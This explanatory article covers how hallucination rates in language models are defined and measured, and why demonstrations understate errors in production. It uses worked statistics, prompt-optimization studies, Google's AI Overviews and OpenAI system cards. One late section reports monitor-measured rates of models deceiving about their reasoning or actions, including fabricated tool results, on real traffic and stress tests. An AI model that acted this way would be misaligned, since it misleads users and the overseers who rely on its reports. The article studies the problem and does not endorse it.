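# Hallucination rates in demonstrations and in production: why they differ and how to measure them across all queries

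## What is a hallucination rate a rate of?

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, calculating which piece is likely to come next. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and many customer support assistants, search tools and document summarizers run on language models. The text these models generate is fluent even when it is false. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given.

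A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of items the evaluators examined. Developers publish such rates when they release a model, often as a single percentage. That percentage depends on which errors the evaluators counted as hallucinations, whether they counted claims, answers or conversations, and which questions they asked the model.

### Errors against the world and errors against a document

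*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each kind of error. A model that writes "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885" makes an error against the world, because there was no such animal. If an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model summarizing it writes that the agency rejected the vaccine, the error is against the document. A checker can catch the vaccine error with the article alone, but catching the tiger error requires knowing something about extinct animals or looking it up. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls errors against the world factuality hallucinations and errors against a document faithfulness hallucinations.

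An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but the text does not support it, so it is a hallucination under the definition above.

Such conflicts matter in practice because many applications use retrieval. Before the model answers, the system looks up documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The answer can then misstate what those documents say, as well as facts about the world.

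Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, trace the term "hallucination" to a 2017 paper on turning data into text and observe that the field still has no single operational definition. Their own broad definition covers any unhedged statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. "Unverified" includes statements without an adequate source, so a true sentence with no citation can count as a hallucination.

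*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats being wrong about the world as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. Bang and colleagues call this a factual failure but not a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. If the model describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that Bang and colleagues invented, that is a hallucination. They argue for separating the two problems because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces how much a model makes up but doesn't add to its knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing knowledge.

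That is a good reason for a model's developer to keep the two apart, but the distinction is less useful to someone measuring a finished application. The user who asked about the Olympics has a wrong answer either way, and an outside evaluator can rarely inspect the training data to find out which kind of error it is. The broader definition suits such an evaluator better, but rates measured under the narrower one will leave out some of the errors it counts. Comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly compares definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

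### Claims, responses and conversations

Once we have defined a hallucination, we still have to choose what to count. A claim is a single statement that someone could check. The sentence "The warranty lasts two years and covers the battery" contains two. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucinated claim, and the conversation-level rate is the share of conversations that do.

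The error rates per claim, per response and per conversation can differ greatly. If each claim has probability p of being false, independently of the others, a response with n claims has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of containing at least one error. With a claim-level rate of 1%, about 18% of 20-claim responses would contain an error, as would about 63% of conversations made up of five such responses. A developer who wants errors in no more than 5% of 20-claim responses needs a claim-level rate of about 0.26%.

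Independence is only an approximation, because errors cluster. A model that confuses two products will probably get the price, the dimensions and the warranty wrong together, and some questions are harder than others. Clustering lowers the response-level rate for a given claim-level rate. With a 1% claim-level rate and 20 claims per response, 1% of responses contain an error if all the false claims are in wholly false responses, and 20% do if no response has more than one false claim. The 18% from the formula is close to the top of that range, so it is better read as a pessimistic estimate than as a prediction.

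OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates in both units for four models, and the average number of correct claims per response. The last column below adds the result of the independence formula, using total claims per response calculated from the other figures (for gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 / 0.955, or about 7.5).

| Model | Claims that are incorrect | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any incorrect claim, if errors were independent |
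|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The formula is far off for two reasons, whose effects can't be separated using the chart. Errors cluster, and OpenAI's response-level figure counts only *major* errors while its claim-level figure counts all of them. This is also how gpt-5-thinking can have nearly the same rate per claim and per response. The choice of unit also changes the ranking, since o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but worse per response.

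Measured progress from one model to the next also depends on whether the rate counts claims or responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to contain an error.

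Read literally, "23% more likely to be correct" means that GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right on these conversations, since no model can exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of false claims fell by 23%. In that case, if errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per response would be enough to limit the drop in the response-level error rate to about 3%. For example, 10 claims at a 2% error rate give a response-level rate of 18.3%, and 12.6 claims at 1.54% give 17.8%.

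The previous release shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

The right unit depends on the purpose. A response-level rate favours short answers, so a developer could lower it by making the model terse. They could also lower a claim-level rate by padding answers with safe, obvious statements. The response-level rate better reflects the risk to someone who will act on a whole answer, such as a customer following repair instructions. Reporting both rates, along with the number of claims per response, makes either tactic visible.

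### The queries behind the rate

The queries that real users send to a deployed system are its production traffic, and the query distribution is how often each kind of query occurs in a given body of queries. Sort the queries into classes so that each belongs to exactly one. Let w be a class's share of the queries and r the response-level rate within that class. Then, for k classes,

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

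This is an identity, so it holds for any model. Suppose 90% of an application's queries are easy, with errors in 1% of responses, and 10% are hard, with errors in 20%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and the hard queries produce more than two thirds of the faulty responses. If the queries were split evenly between easy and hard, the same model would have an overall rate of 10.5%.

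The shares must be in the same unit as the rate. For a claim-level rate, w must be a class's share of all claims, which can differ a lot from its share of queries. If 10% of queries are hard, and answers to hard queries contain 20 claims each while answers to easy ones contain 5, the hard queries account for 31% of the claims.

So a measured rate always belongs to some body of queries, and published figures come from four rather different sorts.

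A demonstration set is the handful of queries that a developer uses to show a system or try it out informally, usually picked because they work. Viewers form an impression of a hallucination rate from it, though often nobody calculates one. The presenter chooses the proportion of each kind of query, and the results may also be edited. A footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes the demonstration clips as edited excerpts.

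A public benchmark is a standard test that evaluators run on many models. It is useful for comparing models because they all face the same questions, but those questions may not resemble any application's traffic. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a typical case. Its makers filtered the questions to be hard for the strongest models of the day, and models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Its error rate does not predict the error rate of a support assistant that can consult the company's manuals.

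A stress set consists of queries chosen because they are likely to cause errors, such as the user-flagged conversations behind the GPT-5.5 figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used the same kind of set, warns readers to expect much higher error rates on the set than in production, and not to treat the set's rates as production rates. Stress sets are good for finding faults and for checking whether a new version has fixed them.

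A representative sample is drawn from production traffic with known probabilities, which let an evaluator project the results to all of that traffic. It is the only one of the four that estimates the overall rate users encounter, and it does so only for the period sampled. Published samples tend to meet this standard loosely. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports hallucinations on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations" but does not give the sampling probabilities.

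The choice of queries can greatly change a measured failure rate. The GPT-5.5 card contains an unusually direct comparison, although for forbidden content and not for hallucination. On deliberately difficult prompts about harassment, the model failed OpenAI's test 17.8% of the time. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, generated a new final answer to each with GPT-5.5, and labelled the answers automatically. From these it estimated that about 0.056% of answers would potentially violate the harassment policy. The rate on the difficult prompts is about 300 times higher. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap, and OpenAI calls the traffic-based method experimental, but an analyst who used the rate on difficult prompts to estimate the rate in ordinary use would be wrong by orders of magnitude.

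### Comparing one rate with another

Even with the queries and the unit fixed, the rate varies with the configuration, meaning the model's version, its instructions, the tools it can use and how much computation it may spend before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers had no errors when the model could search the web, and 88.0% when it could not. Turning search off roughly doubled the response-level rate, from 6.1% to 12.0%. The announcement's headline claim, that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, holds only with search on, since the reduction without search was about 6%.

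In the system card for the same model, published the same day, OpenAI reported a much lower hallucination rate, below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events, with browsing enabled. This need not contradict the 6.1%, since the five areas cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Claim-level rates are also far lower than response-level rates, according to the announcement, because most responses contain many claims.

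A published rate can also depend on how the evaluators treat refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, defines its rate as wrong answers out of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Mistakes by the grader, the person or model that labels each response, can change the rate too.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra leaves most of this out. A table lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark", without describing the queries or the unit. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims about the model's own abilities. This is probably the same test, though the post does not connect the two. If it is, the 4.2% has little to do with whether Astra gets facts about the world right.

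Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate also changed, from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of launch, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size is about as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card does not even give the number of test items.

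The 6.1% for GPT-5.2 is a share of whole answers to ChatGPT queries, with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum. Without the same information about Astra's 4.2%, we cannot compare the two or conclude that hallucination fell by about a third in nine months.

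## Why does a demonstration show fewer hallucinations than real use?

Besides picking easy queries, a presenter can repeat failed takes, and the developer may have spent weeks adjusting the system until those queries worked. These choices lower the hallucination rate the audience sees, even if nobody means to mislead.

### One assistant, two rates

Consider an invented customer support assistant that answers from its company's manuals and help pages. Its queries fall into four classes:

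- Common documented questions, such as how to reset a password, come from many customers, and the help pages answer them.
- Rare documented questions also have an answer in the manuals, but few customers ask them. An example is which battery fits a model that the company discontinued years ago.
- Out-of-scope queries ask for something that the assistant has no information about or no role in answering, such as a competitor's prices.
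- Ambiguous or multi-turn queries are vague ("it still doesn't work") or depend on what the customer wrote several messages earlier.

The table gives the response-level hallucination rate in each class and two mixes of queries, one for the demonstration and one for production.

| Class of query | Hallucination rate | Share of demonstration | Share of production | Contribution to demonstration rate | Contribution to production rate |
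|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, documented | 1% | 90% | 60% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Rare, documented | 6% | 10% | 20% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Out of scope | 25% | 0% | 12% | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Ambiguous or multi-turn | 10% | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.8 points |
| All queries | | 100% | 100% | **1.5%** | **5.6%** |

The hallucination rate in production is nearly four times the rate in the demonstration, although the model is the same and performs equally well on each class of query in both settings. Out-of-scope queries make up 12% of production traffic but cause 54% of the faulty responses, because the assistant often answers them when it should decline.

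In practice the rates within classes usually change too, and it is useful to separate the two kinds of change. Let A and B be two bodies of queries, with overall rates R, class shares w and class rates r. Then, summing over the classes,

R_B − R_A = Σ (w_B − w_A) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_B − r_A) × (w_A + w_B)/2

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within classes. Together they equal the total difference exactly. Demographers call this split Kitagawa's decomposition and use it to compare death rates between populations of different ages.

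For the assistant, the second sum is zero, so the query mix accounts for the whole increase of 4.1 points: −0.3 from common questions, +0.6 from rare ones, +3.0 from out-of-scope queries and +0.8 from ambiguous ones. The demonstration contained no out-of-scope or ambiguous queries, so the calculation uses their production rates instead.

The split is also useful after launch. Suppose the developer teaches the assistant to decline more often, which cuts the out-of-scope rate from 25% to 15%. Meanwhile, customers start asking a wider range of questions, and the mix moves to 50/20/20/10. The overall rate is now 5.7%, slightly worse than before. The split shows that improvement within classes lowered the rate by 1.6 points, while the new mix raised it by 1.7. With only the overall rate, the developer might conclude that the change had failed.

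How much of a change in the hallucination rate counts as "mix" depends on how finely the developer divides the queries. If all rare questions are in one class and the demonstration's were the easier ones, the difference will appear as a change within that class.

### How the queries and results are chosen

The person typing in a demonstration generally knows what information the system has. A product manager who helped assemble the manuals will not ask about a topic they omit, except perhaps to show that the assistant declines politely, so the demonstration leaves out most of the out-of-scope class of queries. It also leaves out much of the rare class, because the product manager tends to ask about popular products that the audience will recognize.

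A presenter who knows the system also words questions differently. The presenter types the product's official name and asks one complete question, whereas a customer may describe "the white one with the round button". Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested a similar change in wording. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and replaced the names of key subjects with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The models were fairly old, however, and the effect varied a lot. Two of them lost 14.6 percentage points each, and GPT-4o, which had also written the reworded questions, lost nothing. Reddy and Karmakar were looking for signs that models had memorized the test, so their result is only indirect evidence about customers' wording.

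The material around the query can also be too clean. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language model that helps find passwords and keys left in code. The model has to assess one particular string, but real code may contain several that look like secrets, and the model can then give a plausible explanation of the wrong one. A test set with only one candidate in each example would not reveal this error, and GitHub warns that a strong score on such a set may reflect an easier problem.

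Presenters also drop queries that went wrong in rehearsal. Suppose the support assistant's presenter tries a large, fair sample of production queries once each and keeps only those answered without an error. A recording of the kept answers has a hallucination rate of zero, whatever the model's true rate. If the presenter asks the kept queries again live, and every query in a class has the same chance of failing on each run, the expected rate is about 5.0%, slightly below the original 5.6%. If instead some queries always fail and the rest never do, rehearsal removes all the failing queries, and the live demonstration has no errors either. Real systems fall between these two cases.

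Repeating failed takes has a similar effect. Models commonly pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same query can produce a correct answer on one run and a false one on the next. If takes are independent, an out-of-scope query with a 25% error rate will fail three times in a row only 1.6% of the time. A presenter who allows three takes will almost always have a correct answer to show, even for the type of query the assistant gets wrong most often.

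When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, it disclosed in a footnote that it had hand-chosen the published samples, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that getting a good sample took "a few tries", and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on topics that were well represented in its training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. It could do poorly on technical or esoteric subjects. At a 50% success rate, three tries yield at least one good sample seven times out of eight. These figures describe the general quality of text from a very old model, so they don't indicate current hallucination rates.

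### What 30 clean answers can rule out

Even a presenter who avoids all these choices will often see no errors, because demonstrations are short. As with claims in a response, if the true rate is p and errors are independent, n queries will all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

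(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty queries without an error are consistent with a true rate of up to about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). To lower the limit to 1%, a developer needs about 300 queries without an error.

The support assistant hallucinates in 5.6% of its responses to production traffic, so 30 queries drawn at random from that traffic have about an 18% chance (0.944³⁰) of producing no hallucinations. With the demonstration's mix of queries, the chance is 64%. It takes 52 random production queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

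The limit from the rule of three applies only to queries like the ones in the run. Thirty clean answers to the demonstration queries are consistent with any hallucination rate on out-of-scope queries, because the run included no such queries.

### Tuning on the test queries

Before a demonstration, developers usually test the system on a small set of queries, fix what went wrong, and test again on the same set. The score improves, but it stops being a fair estimate of the hallucination rate on other queries.

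One reason is that a fix may work only for the queries that prompted it. Suppose two of the 30 queries in the support assistant's test set produce hallucinations, and the developer adds a paragraph to the help pages to address each one. The measured rate drops from 6.7% to zero. The rate in production may hardly drop at all, because it depends on how much those two paragraphs help with other questions from customers.

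A less obvious reason is that developers choose the version that scores best. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each query, and all ten have a true hallucination rate of 5.6%. Each has an 18% chance of a perfect score on 30 fairly drawn queries. If the ten results were independent, there would be an 86% chance that at least one version scored perfectly, and the developer would pick it. Using the same 30 queries every time makes the results more alike, so the real chance is lower, but it cannot be below 18%. The chosen version's score then understates its hallucination rate, even though nobody tuned the prompts to those queries.

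Researchers have measured this bias in automatic prompt optimization, where one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt for another and a program keeps the version that scores best. They scored accuracy or citation quality, not hallucination rates, but the same selection takes place.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, optimized a system that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. They scored the reports from 0 to 1 based on whether the answer was right and whether the citations supported it. On the 24 tasks used to choose among versions, the winning prompt scored 0.202 higher than the original. On 500 tasks about other topics, it scored only 0.079 higher, so the small set overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. The difference between the two gains was 0.123 in this run, and 0.160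 and 0.034 when the team repeated the optimization twice, so a developer can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement to selecting the prompt on a small sample with an unreliable automated grader. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions copied out with their answers, but they found that this did not explain the overstatement. When they tested the prompt on the 24 training questions, the gain was just 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics.

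Copying can matter a great deal on other tasks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had a model decide whether statements count as hearsay under US law. The optimizer raised accuracy on the 64 test items from 68.8% to 73.4% without access to them, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback. The tasks probably explain the difference from the citation experiment. Lumer's system already answered most questions correctly and lost points mainly on its citations, which a list of answers does little to improve, whereas the hearsay score depends only on the yes-or-no answer.

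Changing a prompt to fix some queries can also break others. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's main runs on the hearsay items, accuracy on the 25 items used to choose the prompt rose from 76% to 96%. On 49 unseen items, the new prompt corrected seven answers but made six correct ones wrong, for a net gain of one. Across 17 runs on several tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 points on unseen ones, so most of the improvement carried over.

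Small sets also make it hard to tell versions apart. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on checking claims against documents in which two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 unseen examples.

The usual remedy is to reserve some queries for a final test. This works to the extent that the reserved queries resemble production traffic. *TextReg* (2026) points out that an optimized prompt can do well on unseen examples from the same source while getting worse on related but different tasks. If a developer writes 60 demonstration-style queries and reserves half of them, the final score will be a fair estimate for demonstration-style queries, but not necessarily for production queries.

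### The launch of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, with links to web pages. A language model writes them using what the search engine retrieves. Google released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared absurd examples, including advice to put glue on pizza so the cheese would stick.

Google did far more than rehearse a demonstration before the launch. Its own account, *AI Overviews*, lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), tests on samples of typical user queries, and trials on a proportion of real search traffic. These roughly match the stress sets and representative samples described earlier, although Google did not publish their sizes or results.

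According to Google, most of the queries its tests had missed were ones that people rarely make. Practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, and one of the only pages that addressed it was satire that a geological software company had republished. The Overview repeated the satire and linked to it. The pizza advice came from a joke on a discussion forum, and in a few other cases the system misread ordinary pages.

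The Overview about rocks matched its source but was false, so it is a hallucination under the broader definition used here. Google said that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language model products might, which is defensible if the word covers only answers that don't match their source.

A fair sample of ordinary traffic was very unlikely to include the rocks query. If people ask something once in ten million searches, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time. The launch also led some users to type nonsense that seemed designed to provoke errors, and no sample taken beforehand could have included those queries in the right proportion.

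The screenshots were no better a measure of the overall rate. People select striking failures to share, much as presenters select successes, and Google said many of the images were fake. The company responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including detecting nonsensical queries, limiting satire and relying less on user-written content. It gave no error rate, saying only that accuracy was on par with featured snippets, the web page extracts it had long shown above its search results.

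*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a later study by outside researchers, compared the two features directly on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When an Overview and a snippet appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. This doesn't show which was wrong, but it makes parity with snippets a less reassuring standard.

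Accuracy on difficult questions has improved. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, through Google's search. The resulting article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, however, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. A Google spokesperson objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The second objection is a good reason not to read the 9% error rate as a production rate, but it does not explain the decline in support between two runs of the same test.

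*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. The researchers searched for 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from the Overviews that appeared. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims were not mentioned on the cited pages, while 2.7% of all claims were contradicted by them. 58% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Some of those claims may have had support on social media pages that the researchers did not collect, so the 11.0% figure could be as low as 5.3%. However, more than half of the queries were about sports, and the researchers warn that trending searches may underrepresent the long tail of subjects that few people ask about.

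*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of unsupported statements. In September 2026 the researchers entered 3,611 health questions from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations, many of them long and detailed. After correcting for their automated grader's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims, though from just 74 Overviews.

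Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their results are worse than earlier ones because they used harder questions and a different grader. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because in their data, before the correction, support fell only from 52% on the least complex questions to 46% on the most complex. Results were also similar when they kept only short, single-turn questions. None of these outside teams sampled Google's query logs, so they could not weight their results by what people actually ask.

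## Do measured rates in real use exceed rates in tests?

Error rates in real use are higher than in some formal tests and lower than in others. The available comparisons are with formal tests because developers rarely publish the error rates of demonstrations. The support assistant's rates are invented, so they illustrate how a demonstration can mislead but are not evidence of how real systems behave.

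### ChatGPT queries and public benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a family of models released that August, covers several sets of queries. With web browsing, gpt-5-thinking made a major factual error in 4.8% of its responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It answered 40% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrongly. The model therefore seems about eight times more reliable in real use than in a test.

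However, the two measurements differ in more than their queries. The model had no web access on SimpleQA. A SimpleQA answer is also a single short fact that any error makes wrong, whereas a ChatGPT response contained about 7.5 claims on average and OpenAI counted only major errors. Longer responses have more chances to go wrong, but ignoring minor errors lowers the rate, so it is unclear whether this difference in units raises or lowers the ChatGPT rate relative to the SimpleQA rate.

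The system card for GPT-5.2 allows a comparison of the two bodies of queries without search. The Mashable article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) gives the card's average rates on production-like prompts as 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With browsing, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 5.8%. The article does not state the unit, but these are probably shares of responses, because OpenAI's launch announcement also reported errors in 12.7% of GPT-5.1's answers without search.

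If so, GPT-5 Thinking without search made errors in about 17% of responses to ChatGPT-like prompts and 40% of answers on SimpleQA. This reduces the gap from a factor of eight to 2.4, so most of the original gap probably came from search. The estimate is rough because OpenAI published the 16.8% and 4.8% figures four months apart and may have changed the prompts or the grader in between.

SimpleQA is harder than ChatGPT traffic even when neither involves a search, probably because every SimpleQA question asks for a fact. OpenAI lists writing and coding among ChatGPT's most common uses, and a request to shorten an email, for example, gives the model few chances to get a fact wrong.

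Other benchmarks were easier than ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI also tested its models on LongFact, where questions written by a language model ask for detailed answers about people, places and broad concepts, and on FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* give claim-level rates for both benchmarks. The table compares gpt-5-thinking's rates on these benchmarks with its other rates.

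| Queries | Web search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative of ChatGPT | On | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |
| Representative of ChatGPT | Off | Probably responses with an error | 16.8% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |
| Representative of ChatGPT | On | Claims | 4.5% |
| LongFact and FActScore | On | Claims | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| LongFact and FActScore | Off | Claims | 1.1% to 3.7% |

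Measured in the same unit and with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was between four and seven times higher on ChatGPT-like prompts than on these benchmarks. Even without browsing, its error rate on the benchmarks was lower than its rate on ChatGPT-like prompts with browsing. The older o3 also did worse on ChatGPT-like prompts, where 12.7% of its claims were wrong, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% on the benchmarks with browsing. A developer who tested gpt-5-thinking only on LongFact would expect about one false claim in 125, but would find one in 22 on ChatGPT-like prompts.

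One likely reason for the gap is that LongFact and FActScore ask about well-documented subjects and invite long answers, which contain many facts that are easy to get right. The grading also differed. For the benchmarks, o3 listed the relevant claims in each response and checked them in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. For the ChatGPT-like prompts, OpenAI used a grader that looked for major and minor errors and agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. A stricter grader could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the rates differ by a factor of four or more.

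The ChatGPT figures measure real use only indirectly. OpenAI had the models answer prompts representative of real conversations for the evaluation, so the graded responses are not the ones users received. In the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI cautions that its research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explains that it wanted to focus on cases where errors harm the user's experience. Using flagged conversations also reduces the grading needed to find errors. If 5% of responses contain an error, an evaluator has to grade 1,000 representative responses to find about 50 faulty ones.

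Flagged conversations, unlike a representative sample, can also be used to test whether a model repeats the particular error that a user flagged. OpenAI measured how often Astra did this and how often it made any error. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings with very little reasoning before the answer.

A short calculation shows why error rates on such a set are far above those in production. Let r be the chance that a system makes an error on a particular query, and R the average of r over all production traffic. Suppose users flag every faulty response with the same probability. A query then enters the flagged set in proportion to its r. If the same system answers the flagged queries again, its expected error rate is

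average of r² / average of r = R + Var(r) / R

where Var(r) is the variance of r across the traffic. A variance cannot be negative, so the flagged rate is never below R, and it equals R only if every query is equally risky.

The support assistant's production rate, R, is 5.6%. Out-of-scope queries cause 54% of its faulty responses, so they would also make up 54% of the flagged set. If all queries within a class are equally likely to fail, the assistant's rate on the flagged set would be 16.2%, almost three times R. The flagged rate would be higher if the likelihood of failure varies within classes, and would reach 100% if each query either always fails or never does. An evaluator who knows only the flagged rate therefore cannot calculate the production rate from it.

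The formula assumes that users notice all errors equally often, which they surely do not. A customer finds out quickly that a reset code does not work, but may never learn that the assistant got the length of a warranty wrong. Flagged conversations therefore underrepresent plausible errors that users rarely check.

Test sets built from earlier models' errors can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two models are equally accurate overall but have different weak spots, the second will do better on a set built from the first one's errors. OpenAI describes a similar effect elsewhere in the Astra card, where older models do badly on a collection of adversarial prompts. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The card does not give the share of the flagged conversations that came from each earlier model, so the size of any such advantage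 for Astra is unknown.

### Real traffic and stress tests for the same model

The GPT-5.2 card compares real traffic with stress sets more directly, although it covers deception, which OpenAI defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Deception overlaps with hallucination because OpenAI's categories include fabricated facts and citations, and false reports of what a tool returned. An ordinary factual mistake would usually not count as deception.

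To measure the rate in production, OpenAI ran automated monitors over large samples of traffic from a pre-release trial in which some users received the new model. The monitors read the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. OpenAI also ran five tests designed to provoke deception.

| Queries | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts similar to traffic that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
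| Questions that need browsing, with a broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were both deceptive more often on every stress set than in real traffic. Depending on the set, the stress rate was 1.2 to 4.5 times the production rate for GPT-5.1 and 3 to 55 times for GPT-5.2.

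This makes it hard to convert a stress rate into a production rate with a fixed factor. OpenAI uses such a factor for another test in the same card, a test for harmful stereotypes. It chose prompts for that test that were about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, and it divides the result by ten. Dividing the deception test rates by ten would give production estimates for GPT-5.2 of 0.5% to 8.9%, depending on the test.

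The stress sets did not reliably show even the direction of change. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception fell by about four fifths in real traffic but rose on the coding tasks and on both versions of the missing-image test. OpenAI found that the strict answer format explained part of the increase. Some prompts, for example, demanded only an integer, and GPT-5.2 gave one when it should have pointed out that there was no image. This fault matters to developers whose customers upload images, but few ChatGPT conversations are likely to combine a missing image with such an instruction.

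### Invented package names

Real users' questions can also be easier than questions written for a test. An example comes from programming, where models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Checking whether the name exists is easy and requires no judgment about what counts as a factual error. These hallucinations are also a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

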